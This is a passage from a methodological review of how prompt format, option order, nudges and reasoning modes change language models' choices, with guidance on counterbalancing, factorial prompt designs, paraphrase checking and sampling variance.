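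Ge and colleagues suggest that asking conversational models for mathematics makes them wordier without making them better at the calculation. That would explain the result only if the models wrote the calculation before the answer letter. The prompts mentioned the letter first but did not require either order, and the researchers didn't separate responses by which came first. If the models wrote the letter first, the wording of the request changed their choices, not the explanations.

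The finding is therefore not evidence that short reasoning beats long reasoning. A cleaner test would make the models write the sentence or calculation before the letter.

### Does mathematical training cause the split?

Some open-weight models come in both a conversational and a reasoning version, which allows closer comparisons. In each of three such pairs, the version trained for mathematical reasoning chose more like a player who picks the option with the higher average payoff. Ge and colleagues conclude that this training is a key cause of the split between conversational and reasoning models.

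But the reasoning versions also tend to write more before they answer, so the split could come from what training taught the models about gambles or from the calculation they do each time. The history of one pair makes the second explanation plausible. The conversational Olmo-3-7B-Instruct started from an early version of Olmo-3-7B-Think that had already gone through a first stage of reasoning training. The fitted parameter for gains was 1,000 for that early version and 309 for the Instruct model after its own first stage of training. Reasoning training evidently had no lasting effect on how the model chose between gambles.

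Three pairs of gambles are also a narrow basis for a claim about decisions under uncertainty. The researchers modelled them on classic problems in which people often depart from the option with the higher average payoff, which probably explains why people's choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with the higher average. In pair 1, choosing the option with the lower average reduces the average payoff by only about 1%. The results show that reasoning models act as if only average payoffs matter. This makes their choices steady, but not necessarily right for a user who can't afford to risk ending up with nothing.

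### Nudges

A nudge, such as preselecting one option, steers people by changing how a choice is presented, without removing options or changing the stakes much. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) tested eight models on a game in which the player picks one of several baskets of prizes. The number of each prize in a basket is hidden, and the player can spend a few points to reveal these numbers one at a time.

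In some games, the player could accept a default basket at the start. People ended up with that basket in 51% of games without the offer and 88% with it. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and the reasoning model o3-mini accepted the default almost every time. This was a good choice because the default basket had the most prizes. With the offer, GPT-4o's average score rose from 163 to 180 points, close to people's 175.

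In other games, players first saw a suggested basket, picked at random, and its largest number. People took the suggestion 37% of the time and the models between 62% and 99%. Here, taking it so often lowered the models' average scores to 159 or less, compared with 172 for people.

Neither asking the models to think step by step nor showing them examples of human play removed this sensitivity, though thinking step by step changed some choices. The low temperature of 0.2 probably exaggerates the contrast with people, because it magnifies small preferences. The later journal article, *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, 2026), reports that newer reasoning models can come closer to human levels of sensitivity, but only in some configurations and with a lot of computation.

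### Switching reasoning on and off

Comparing a reasoning model with a different conversational model mixes the effect of reasoning with every other difference between them. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, avoided this by testing the same six models with reasoning off and with reasoning set to high. The models shopped in a simulated online grocery, choosing one of two products in each of six categories. Across 3,600 shopping trips, the researchers promoted each product equally often, so models would choose the promoted product 50% of the time if the promotion had no effect.

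| Cue | Reasoning off | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Product labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

Reasoning weakened the effect of preselection and slightly strengthened the effect of the satisfaction label. Even with high reasoning, preselection kept most of its effect on average, but the models varied widely. Gemini 3.5 Flash went from choosing the preselected product 84% of the time to 48%, which left practically no effect. GPT-5.4-mini went from choosing the product with the satisfaction label 91% of the time to 99%.

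Halimeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning changes which outside influences affect the models' choices but doesn't make the models more robust. Reasoning may instead have helped the models use the information better. They were asked to buy food for a meal with friends and given no other criteria, so high customer satisfaction was a fairly good reason to choose a brand of pasta, while a preselected box was a poor one. The experiment can't show whether reasoning would also strengthen the effect of a worthless cue that looked like a reason.

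*Reading Too Much into Context* (Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) tests something closer to that case. It places a report about other organisations' experiences before an everyday workplace decision, such as whether to get a second proofread. The table shows how often Qwen3-32B took the less cautious option.

| Report before the question | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 33.3% |
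| Things went badly | 15.0% | 3.1% |
| Things went well | 70.6% | 88.1% |

Compared with no report, a favourable report raised the rate by 31 percentage points with thinking off and by 55 with it on. The effect of unfavourable reports also grew, but the increase was small enough that it could be chance. With thinking on, the model was more consistent after each kind of report. After unfavourable reports, for example, the rate was 3.1%, so the model chose caution almost every time. But the gap between the rates after favourable and unfavourable reports grew from 56 to 85 points. Reasoning can therefore make a model's choices more consistent across repeated runs of the same prompt while making them depend more on what the prompt says.

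The researchers read 48 of the model's reasoning texts, and all of them used the report to support the recommendation. Of these, 25 did so after mentioning a limit of the evidence. In the proofreading case, the reasoning described the report as suggesting a correlation, not a strict rule, but still cited it as grounds for publishing after one proofread. These texts were not a random sample, and the reasons they gave may not have caused the model's choices. The comparison also covers only one model and one answer format.

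### Calculation and judgement

Reasoning may steady a choice mainly when the model can calculate the answer, which would explain these results. In pair 2, almost any correct reasoning will compare 4,000 with 3,500, whichever option comes first. In terms of the earlier formula, the prompt may change which *r* the model writes, but nearly every *r* leads to the same choice. Calculation can't determine whether a caption needs a second proofread, so the model has to find other reasons, and a report placed just before the question supplies them.

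The vote on who survives also fits this account. A reader can work out that voting A is always safe, and the models that reasoned first voted B much less often under the group wording.

Problems whose best strategy is hard to work out fall in between. In the basket game, finding that strategy means weighing the cost of each reveal against what it might show, and the reasoning model o3-mini still earned less than people did after random suggestions. Bandit problems are similar. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* compared prompts that asked only for a choice with prompts that encouraged the model to "think out loud", and also tested reasoning models.

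In a ten-round game with two arms, the players' regret differed by only about one poor choice, so there was little for reasoning to improve. In a 300-round game with four arms and drifting rewards, reasoning lowered the models' regret substantially, in some cases below that of standard algorithms, but people still had the lowest regret.

The account remains a hypothesis because the evidence for each half comes from different experiments. The gamble study compared different models, while the studies that switched reasoning on and off in the same model used shopping and workplace decisions. A direct test would give one model both kinds of problem, with and without reasoning, after the same irrelevant report. If the account is right, reasoning should reduce the report's influence on the choice between an 80% chance of 5,000 and a certain 3,500, and increase its influence on the decision about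 the second proofread.

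## Do answer format, option order and layout change choices?

A report about other workplaces at least contains something that a model could take as a reason. The layout of a prompt doesn't. Here is one decision in two layouts:

> Which do you choose? (A) $50 for certain (B) a 50% chance of $110, otherwise nothing. Answer only with (A) or (B).

> OPTION 1 - a 50% chance of $110, otherwise nothing || OPTION 2 - $50 for certain || YOUR CHOICE -

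The lower prompt uses different capitalization, separators and labels. It also lists the gamble first and leaves out the answer instruction. None of these differences is a reason to take or refuse the gamble.

### Layout and accuracy

Most of the early evidence comes from tests with correct answers. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote a grammar that generates different layouts of the same prompt. It varies the capitals in field names such as "Passage" and "Answer", the punctuation after them, the spacing between fields and the numbering of options. For each of 53 tasks, they drew ten layouts at random and subtracted the lowest accuracy from the highest. The median difference was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76 points, with LLaMA-2-13B. Layouts that suited one model often didn't suit another,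 so comparing two models in a single layout could rank the worse one higher.

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character separating the few worked examples before each question, trying 30 in all. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the gap between the best and worst character was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. Any of the three models could rank first, depending on the character chosen.

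GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" as the separator and 33.0% with "?", a gap of 45.6 points. It averaged 69.3% across separators, with a standard deviation of 8.8, so the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. The question mark is also the most meaningful of the characters, since it could suggest that the example before it still needs an answer. GPT-4o's typical sensitivity to separators was therefore much smaller than 45.6 points.

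Liu and Chu offer a partial explanation for such effects. In the small models they studied, two prompts with the same meaning begin with nearly identical internal representations that diverge from layer to layer. When they forced the representations to match at one layer, the models became less sensitive to the wording.

It is unclear how much model size reduces sensitivity to prompt changes. Su and colleagues found Llama-3.1-70B no steadier than the 8B version. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* found that larger models were less sensitive among the 50 open models it covered, but it measured how combinations of words contribute to a model's score for the right answer rather than measuring accuracy. Most of the strong contributions changed substantially between templates even when the answer stayed the same.

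### Wrong answers or misread answers?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the prompt sensitivity found in earlier work arose because scoring software failed to recognise correct answers. A model with a measured accuracy of 33% may therefore have answered more than 33% of the questions correctly. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and compared conventional scoring rules with a judge, a second language model that decided whether each reply matched the correct answer.

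One conventional rule is likelihood scoring, in which the model never writes a reply. The software looks up the probability of each option label as the next token and counts the most likely label as the model's answer. In this invented example, B is correct:

| Next token | Template 1 | Template 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "The" | 96% | 96% |
| "A" | 1% | 2% |
| "B" | 2% | 1% |
| Anything else | 1% | 1% |
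| **Answer by likelihood scoring** | B | A |
| **What the model would usually write** | "The answer is B" | "The answer is B" |

The model's most likely output is almost always the start of a sentence rather than an option label, so the scoring depends on two tiny label probabilities that are weak evidence of its answer. A change of one percentage point in each is then enough to turn a right answer into a wrong one. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) summarises research in which the most likely label often differed from the answer the model wrote out, especially in models that were worse at following instructions. Written answers were also more stable when the order of the options changed.

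The other conventional rule is rigid answer matching. The model writes a reply, but the software accepts only certain forms. If it requires the reply to start with "B", it marks "The answer is B" as wrong even when B is correct. Suppose a model chooses the right answer 80% of the time under each of two templates, but starts its reply with a bare letter 95% of the time under one and 50% of the time under the other. If the form of the reply is independent of whether the answer is right, measured accuracy is 76% under the first template and 40% under the second.

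Sclar and colleagues used likelihood scoring for their main results, and found even larger gaps between prompt formats when they required the start of the reply to match the expected answer.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The judge also made rankings of the four open models more consistent, raising the average correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92. A judge isn't always necessary, because rule-based scoring was about as steady on the mathematics benchmark, where the software could recognise equivalent expressions.

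The reply has limits even for accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, which has much harder science questions, the correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Judges can also be sensitive to prompts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two equivalent sets of judge instructions on ten questions and found that the majority verdict changed on several. The judge in Hua and colleagues' study had an easier task, comparing a response with a known answer, and using a different model as the judge barely changed the results.

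For the human check, annotators read one model's replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The replies were all correct or all incorrect for 73% of the questions, but for only 52% of those from GPQA Diamond. For the rest, the model was correct under some templates and incorrect under others. Average accuracy does not show these changes when gains on some questions cancel out losses on others.

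### How steady are current models?

The best current models rarely fail easy questions, but they still answer some inconsistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each made up of an original and three close variants that rename things, reorder clauses or alter the picture. Each model answered every question six times. A judge model marked the replies, so scoring errors account for few of the failures.

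The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% on a much stricter measure, the chance of getting all 16 answers right when a model answers each of the four questions in a family four times. If a model was right in *c*ⱼ of its six runs on question *j*, its score for the family is

Πⱼ C(*c*ⱼ, 4) / C(6, 4)

Suppose a model answers three of a family's four questions correctly in all six runs and the fourth in five of six. Its single-try accuracy is 23/24, or 96%, but its strict score for the family is 1 × 1 × 1 × 5/15, or 33%, so a small error rate can lower the strict score a lot. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the strict measure, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% and 63.0%.

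These drops don't directly measure sensitivity to wording. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed in all six runs, and the other half from questions that it failed in only some. The variants can also have different answers from the original, and Kelly and colleagues kept a variant only if at least one model in a test panel had failed it. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which suggests that it was harder.

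Misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers. On families without images, which are closer to most decision tasks, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the strict measure. But these questions have one clear answer, and a model may be much less consistent when two options are almost equally good.

### When there is no right answer

The argument about scoring applies only partly to decisions, although misread replies do distort decision experiments. Suppose a model takes the gamble in 50 of 100 runs, but the software discards 20 of those 50 replies because they start with an explanation. The recorded rate is then 30 out of 80, or 37.5%. A new answer instruction that only stopped the explanations would raise the recorded rate to 50%, so the model would appear 12.5 points more willing to gamble.

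Once the software reads every reply correctly, though, any difference beyond chance is a real change in behaviour. A judge can recognise that "B" and "I'd take the gamble" are the same answer, but taking the gamble and taking the $50 are different choices. A decision task measures which option the model chooses, and neither option is wrong. The human check by Hua and colleagues also tracked only whether answers were right, so a model that gave a different wrong answer under each template would have counted as perfectly consistent.

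Asking for a probability for each option avoids some parsing problems but changes the task. In the five-button game, GPT-4 spread its presses too evenly when asked this way. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) found that the choice probabilities a model stated differed from those implied by its actual choices.

Models also struggle to match their choices to stated probabilities. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), models had to choose each of two actions with a prescribed probability. When the probabilities were unequal, frontier models picked the more likely action almost every time. With access to a randomiser, they came close to the prescribed rates, picking the less likely action in 168 to 179 of 960 decisions, compared with an expected 166. A model that reports a 70% chance of choosing the $50 may therefore choose it in nearly every run.

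### Unrelated reports in six formats

The study by Zheng and colleagues, in which thinking increased Qwen3-32B's response to favourable reports, also tested the effect of format, using eight models and 24 everyday workplace decisions. In one, an arts centre can either try a new way of folding greeting cards on ten of 80 sets first or use it on all 80. The table shows how often the models took the less cautious option with no report about other organisations, and how many percentage points that rate changed after an unfavourable or favourable report.

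| Model | No report | After unfavourable report | After favourable report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.9% | −0.1 | +19.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 44.7% | −5.0 | +24.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.6% | −14.9 | +24.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48.2% | −31.4 | +13.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.9% | −19.1 | +26.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.5% | −49.9 | +17.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 42.7% | −36.0 | +36.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.8% | −40.1 | +42.0 |

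In response to unfavourable reports, GPT-5.6 Sol went from an even split to choosing caution 99.5% of the time, nearly the largest shift possible. All eight models answered without reasoning first.

These figures are averages over six formats and both option orders. The formats combine two label styles with three positions for the instruction to answer only with a label. For the five open models together, the effects were:

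| Answer instruction | Labels | Unfavourable report | Favourable report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A / B | −8.5 | +14.8 |
| None | (A) / (B) | −10.2 | +21.4 |
| End of the question | A / B | −16.0 | +19.5 |
| End of the question | (A) / (B) | −24.4 | +25.4 |
| System message | A / B | −10.0 | +20.0 |
| System message | (A) / (B) | −15.4 | +28.1 |

The average effect had the same direction in every format, both overall and for each of the three commercial models, but its size varied widely. The effect of unfavourable reports was almost three times as large in one format as in another. Gemma's response to them reversed between some formats, so its average of −0.1 partly reflects effects that cancelled out. A study using only one format could have found that unfavourable reports make Gemma either more or less cautious.

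Part of the variation may come from how the researchers collected the answers. They allowed only "(A)" or "(B)" as a reply, even when the question labelled its options A and B without brackets. This makes every answer readable but, like likelihood scoring, it records only which permitted label is more likely, even when the model would otherwise have written something else. Bare labels gave smaller effects in all six comparisons, possibly because they didn't match the permitted replies. Letting the models answer freely and reading their full replies would show whether the difference remains.

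The reports are also somewhat relevant to the decisions. The report for the greeting-card decision describes unrelated industrial processes and says it makes no recommendations for any particular workplace. But the unfavourable version adds that problems cost less where organisations first tried new procedures on a limited scale, which is a fairly good reason to start with ten sets.

A second experiment with the five open models gives clearer evidence of mistakes. The models had to pick the cheapest product that met a list of requirements, after reading reviews that covered only matters such as packaging and the tone of customer service. Reviews that criticised the right product or praised the wrong one raised the average probability of a wrong choice from 9% to 20%. Praise for the wrong product made models 19 percentage points more likely to choose it, but criticism also made them 17 points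 more likely to do so, which means that mentioning a product mattered far more than what the reviews said about it.

In the workplace decisions, an instruction to critically evaluate outside information helped only partly. It cut the open models' average response to unfavourable reports from 14.1 to 8.9 points but didn't reduce their response to favourable ones. The instruction also made these models more cautious when there was no report.

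### Option order

Swapping the two options also changed the average effect of the reports. Many models favour whichever option comes first. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026), GPT-4o recommended the first of two products in 56% of nearly 15,000 trials, and in about 65% when the sales message on one product had little effect. Llama-3.1-8B picked the first product about 97% of the time. The bias varies greatly between models. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), which tested lists of five hotels, most models were nearly neutral, but Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the first hotel by about 26 points. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that telling models to ignore position doesn't reliably remove the effect.

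Option order matters most when the model is uncertain. In *Consider, Then Choose*, Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B sort messages into 20 categories without reasoning, and also asked it about each category separately to remove any effect of order. Shuffling the list changed more than a third of the answers when the separate scores gave the top category a probability below 80%, and 7% when they gave it at least 99.9%. The model appeared confident in its full-list answers in both cases, so that confidence is a poor guide to whether order decided the choice. Order effects are likely to be especially strong in decision tasks that deliberately offer closely matched options.

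Order also matters more when there are more options. In the same tests, shuffling the options changed about 5% of answers when there were two and 17% to 19% when there were 20. Shuffling changed an average of 13% of answers across five datasets for GPT-6 Luna, a newer commercial model, although it always gave the same answer when the researchers repeated a request exactly.

With two options, the remedy is to run both orders equally often and average the results, which experimenters call counterbalancing. The rows below are invented:

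| Behaviour | Takes $50 when listed first | Takes $50 when listed second | Average | Picks first option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers $50, ignores order | 70% | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Prefers $50, favours first option | 90% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Indifferent, ignores order | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks first option | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% |

The last two rows have the same average, although one model has no preference and the other never responds to the content. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) gives a real example of the second pattern, in which a model called Laya answered "A" with a probability of 0.83 when A stood for poor people and 0.84 when A stood for rich people. The average alone would make Laya look unbiased between the two groups, so experimenters should also report how often the model picks the first option.

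The average describes how a model behaves when both orders are equally common, but this isn't quite the same as its preference without the order effect. In the second row, the odds of taking the $50 are 9 to 1 when it comes first and 1 to 1 when it comes second. If being listed first multiplies an option's odds by a fixed factor, the odds without that advantage are √(9 × 1) = 3 to 1, or 75%, compared with the average of 70%. This calculation doesn't work if a model always picks the same option in one of the orders, because the odds are then zero or infinite.

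Swapping the contents of A and B changes both the position and the label of each option, so it can't show whether the model favours a position or a label. Separating the two requires changing the labels but keeping the order. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) did this by numbering long lists in reverse, and the models still favoured early positions. Earlier research summarised in *From Retrieval to Weights* traced the bias mainly to the labels, so the cause may depend on the model and the number of options.

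Running every order quickly becomes impractical as the number of options grows, since five options have 120 possible orders. A common shortcut is to rotate the list so that each option appears once in every position. But rotation mostly preserves which options are neighbours. In the rotations of blue, green, red and yellow, green comes immediately after blue in three of the four lists. A different starting order would give different neighbours. Averaging over rotations cut the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that changed after a shuffle to less than 1% with two options, but only to 10% or 11% with 20.

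Huang and colleagues removed the remaining effect by having the model score each option on its own, keeping only the few best and rotating those in order of their scores. The original order therefore never reaches the model. Shuffling the options changed none of Qwen3-8B's answers, and accuracy on the two 20-option tasks was within about a point of the accuracy from averaging over rotations.

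## How are prompt variants designed and sampled?

Averaging results over both option orders controls for order, but prompts also differ in labels, layout, setting and wording. No experiment can cover every combination, so the experimenter has to choose which prompts to run and how often to run each one. Those choices limit what the results can show.

### What has to stay fixed

A written specification of the decision makes clear what counts as a variant. For the choice between $50 and a gamble, it could state that the player chooses once, one option pays $50 for certain, the other pays $110 with a 50% chance and otherwise nothing, the player keeps the winnings, and the reply names one option. Every variant should state all of this and add nothing else that bears on the choice.

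In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) sets a similar rule for prompts that ask models to label or grade text. Variants must share the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. Experimenters can still change the answer format or ask for reasoning, but Messing treats these as separate factors because they may change what the experiment measures.

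The distinction matters for the analysis because an experimenter picks the versions of a factor to learn the effect of exactly those versions, while wordings are more like the people in an opinion poll. The effect of one particular sentence is of little interest, but experimenters do need to know how much choices vary across the sentences that someone might reasonably have written.

Some experiments vary the decision as well as the prompt. In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with every toss. The average prize is infinite, yet most people would pay little to play. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) asked models for the most they would pay. It presented eight versions of the game, each with and without a cue referring to humans and with and without a statement of the game's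 average value before the question, for a total of 32 templates. But one version ends the game after 20 tosses, which makes the average prize finite. If a model names a different price for that version, the change isn't prompt sensitivity, because the problem itself is different.

### Five factors in 6, 16 or 32 prompts

Suppose an experimenter wants to vary five features of the $50 prompt, with two versions of each: the order of the options, their labels, whether the odds appear as a percentage or a fraction, the position of the answer instruction, and whether the prompt asks for reasoning.

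The smallest design changes one feature of a base prompt at a time, which takes six prompts. It measures the effect of each change, but it can't detect interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another.

*Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) varied the language of the prompt and the language of the response, and measured the average response length in words.

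| | English response | Norwegian response |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 427.8 | 203.8 |
| Norwegian prompt | 268.2 | 344.6 |

When the prompt and response are both in English, switching only the prompt to Norwegian shortens the response by about 160 words, and switching only the response shortens it by 224. When both were Norwegian, responses averaged 345 words, whereas adding the two separate reductions would predict 44.

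A full factorial design tests every combination of factor versions, so five factors with two versions each require 32 prompts. Researchers can use it to detect all 26 interactions: ten between two factors, ten among three, five among four and one among all five. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' 32 prompt designs form a full factorial, but GPT-3.5 was the only model they ran on all 32. Such a design has 31 effects, counting the five factors' individual effects, and more than half involve three or more factors. These are usually small, and *Chapter 6 Fractional factorial designs* calls devoting so much of an experiment to them probably wasteful.

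A half fraction uses 16 of the 32 prompts. To build one, the experimenter codes the two versions of each factor as +1 and −1, writes out all 16 combinations of the first four factors, and sets the fifth to the product of the other four, a method that *Causal Inference for Multiple Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* (2019) describes. In every prompt, then,

*x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₄*x*₅ = 1, and therefore *x*₁*x*₂ = *x*₃*x*₄*x*₅

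The second equation follows because each *x* squared is 1. The interaction between factors 1 and 2 therefore has the same pattern of plus and minus signs as the interaction among factors 3, 4 and 5, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Statisticians call this aliasing. Here the interaction between any two factors is aliased with the interaction among the other three, and the effect of each single factor is aliased with the interaction among the other four. If interactions of three or more factors are negligible, the experiment can still estimate the effects of all five factors and all ten pairwise interactions separately.

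*Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015) calls a design with this property a resolution V design. Halving the number of prompts again, to eight, would give at best resolution III, where the effect of at least one factor is aliased with (can't be separated from) the interaction between two others. What looks like an effect of option order might then be an interaction between, say, labels and reasoning.

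The table compares the designs, each with 480 runs and an assumed variance of 0.21 per run. This is the variance when a model picks an option 70% of the time (0.7 × 0.3).

| Design | Prompts | Runs per prompt | Standard error of one factor's effect | Interactions it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One change at a time | 6 | 80 | 7.2 points | None |
| Half fraction | 16 | 30 | 4.2 points | All 10 pairs, if three-factor interactions are negligible |
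| Full factorial | 32 | 15 | 4.2 points | All 26 |

The two factorial designs also estimate each factor's effect more precisely. Each version of a factor appears in half of the runs, so each comparison uses two groups of 240 runs, rather than the two groups of 80 available when changing one feature at a time.

*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) used a half fraction of this kind to study five optional changes to the design and training of a small language model. One change, an extra gate in the attention layers, reduced the model's prediction error by 0.019 when it was the only change. Averaged over the 16 combinations, the gate increased the error by 0.002, which was within the noise. Testing only one change at a time would therefore have made the gate look useful.

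Sengupta trained every combination twice. Repetition shows how much results vary by chance, but it can't separate aliased effects because the repeats have the same pattern of plus and minus signs. Separating them requires new combinations, such as some from the other half of the 32.

Factorial designs don't work when a prompt has room for only a few components. An experimenter might have seven optional pieces of advice but want only three in each prompt, because long prompts can make models reason less well. *TCARD* (Xie, Lekivetz and Deng, 2026) constructs designs for this case in which all components appear equally often, and all pairs of components appear together equally often, or as nearly so as possible. With *n* prompts that each contain *k* of *p* components, the targets are *nk*/*p* appearances per component and *nk*(*k* − 1)/(*p*(*p* − 1)) per pair. Seven prompts with three of seven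 components can meet both targets exactly, with three appearances per component and one per pair. Because adding one component always means dropping another, these experiments can show which components work better than others, but not whether including any of them is better than including nothing in its place.

### Where do the wordings come from?

Hand-written templates give the most control, because the author knows exactly what changed. But there are usually few of them, and they reflect one person's habits. A benchmark's own prompt may also be atypical. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) found in *State of What Art?* that four older OpenAI models scored higher with a benchmark's original instructions than with the average paraphrase in 72.5% of cases.

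A grammar of formats produces far more variants. Sclar and colleagues used one, and *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler version that changes the separator, the spacing or the operator (such as the colon after "Answer") one at a time and keeps every new template. Combining five separators, four kinds of spacing and five operators would give 100 layouts. These variants rarely need to be checked for changes in meaning, but they all use the same wording.

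Experimenters usually vary the wording by asking a language model for paraphrases. Mizrahi and colleagues used three methods to generate about 5,000 paraphrases with GPT-3.5 for 25 tasks, and an annotator checked every one. The table shows the share that were valid on LMentry, a set of simple language tasks, and BIG-bench Hard, a set of harder reasoning tasks.

| Method | What GPT-3.5 did | LMentry | BIG-bench Hard |
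|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Reworded an existing instruction | 88.5% | 85.4% |
| Chain-of-thought | Described the task, then wrote instructions for it | 96.0% | 81.3% |
| Gradual | Worked from a description and examples, in three separate calls | 78.8% | 85.9% |

The method that produced the most valid paraphrases on one benchmark produced the fewest on the other, so a method's error rate on old tasks is a poor predictor of its error rate on new ones.

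The request for paraphrases also determines which wordings are sampled. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini for five paraphrases at once, "preserving the original meaning and avoiding negations". In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked for changes in structure or tone, then discarded any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. This filter removes near-copies, but small edits can change results a great deal. When Mizrahi and colleagues replaced "excludes" with "lacks", the average accuracy of one model fell by 28 points and that of a larger model in the same family rose by 46.

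The effect of paraphrasing also depends on which part of the prompt is reworded. Mizrahi and colleagues reworded the instruction that accompanies every question in a task and found that model rankings often changed. Lunardi and colleagues reworded each question separately and found fairly stable rankings, although scores fell. These results are compatible because a bad instruction affects every question, whereas the effects of rewording questions separately partly cancel out over thousands of them. The 34 models in Lunardi and colleagues' study also ranged from 24% to 87% in average accuracy, and differences that large are hard to reverse. A decision experiment that uses one scenario resembles the shared-instruction case, because the effects of its wording can't cancel out across questions.

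### Checking that the meaning survived

People are the usual standard for checking paraphrases, but they don't always agree. In the study by Mizrahi and colleagues, two annotators who checked the same paraphrases agreed on 95% of those for LMentry and 92% of those for BIG-bench Hard. Because most paraphrases were valid, the annotators would often have agreed by chance. Agreement corrected for chance was 0.77 for LMentry and 0.49 for BIG-bench Hard, where 1 is perfect, so they agreed much less about which paraphrases were bad.

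People can also do the task themselves. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave the same reworded instructions for grading text to five models and ten human annotators, and measured how well the grades agreed across wordings. Agreement was 0.80 for people and averaged 0.40 for the models. If people had also changed their grades, the rewording would probably have changed the task. The comparison is rough because the paper rescaled the human figures to run from 0 to 1, which may exaggerate the gap.

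Using models to check paraphrases is cheaper than using people. Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini judge whether each paraphrase asked for the same information as the original. A separate model then tested whether each text implied the other. The test must run in both directions because "a 50% chance of $110" implies "a chance of winning money", so a one-way test could pass a paraphrase that had lost the probability and the amount. When people checked about 1,250 of the pairs that passed, they judged 92% to 98% to be equivalent, depending on the dataset.

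The main weakness of this procedure is that GPT-4.1-mini both wrote and checked the paraphrases, so it may miss changes of meaning that it introduced itself. Models can also miss changes that matter to a decision. In the FRAGILE benchmark, a model judge gave full marks to a rewrite that turned a possible disaster into a certain one.

Similarity scores are the weakest check. They compare numerical representations of two texts, and texts on the same topic with similar words score high. Replacing "wins $110" with "loses $110" changes only one word but reverses the decision. Subasic and colleagues used grading prompts with an average similarity of 0.93, yet agreement between the resulting grades ranged from 0 to 0.7, so a high similarity score doesn't guarantee the same answers. Agreement was no higher for more similar prompts, but nearly all the similarity scores lay between 0.92 and 0.95, so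 the study could hardly have detected a relationship.

Mizrahi and colleagues concluded that checking paraphrases by hand may be unnecessary, because removing the invalid ones barely changed the ranking of models. Every model had read the same bad paraphrases, so their effects largely cancelled out in the comparison. A study of how often one model takes the gamble has no comparison between models to cancel these effects. A better check for decision tasks is to give each variant to someone who hasn't seen the specification and have them reconstruct the specification from the text. Any missing or altered entry shows what the paraphrase changed.

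### How many prompts, and how many runs of each?

Suppose an experimenter samples *P* prompts and runs each one *N* times. If *σ*ᵦ² is the variance between prompts' true choice rates and *σ*ᵥᵥ² is the variance between runs of the same prompt, the variance of the overall average is

Var(average) = *σ*ᵦ²/*P* + *σ*ᵥᵥ²/(*PN*)

Running the same prompts more times reduces only the second term. For example, suppose a study has 400 runs in total, a standard deviation between prompts of 0.15 (a variance of 0.0225) and a within-prompt variance of 0.21.

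| Prompts | Runs of each | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0.152 | ±30 points |
| 4 | 100 | 0.078 | ±15 points |
| 40 | 10 | 0.033 | ±6 points |
| 400 | 1 | 0.024 | ±5 points |

With one prompt, counting only the variation between runs gives a standard error of √(0.21/400) = 0.023. That is correct for this exact prompt, but if the result is used as an estimate for prompts in general, its standard error is more than six times as large.

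Repeating runs is similarly limited in other settings. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) split the variance of scores on a coding benchmark and found that between 59% and 95% of it, depending on the model, did not come from run-to-run chance, so no number of repeats could have removed that part.

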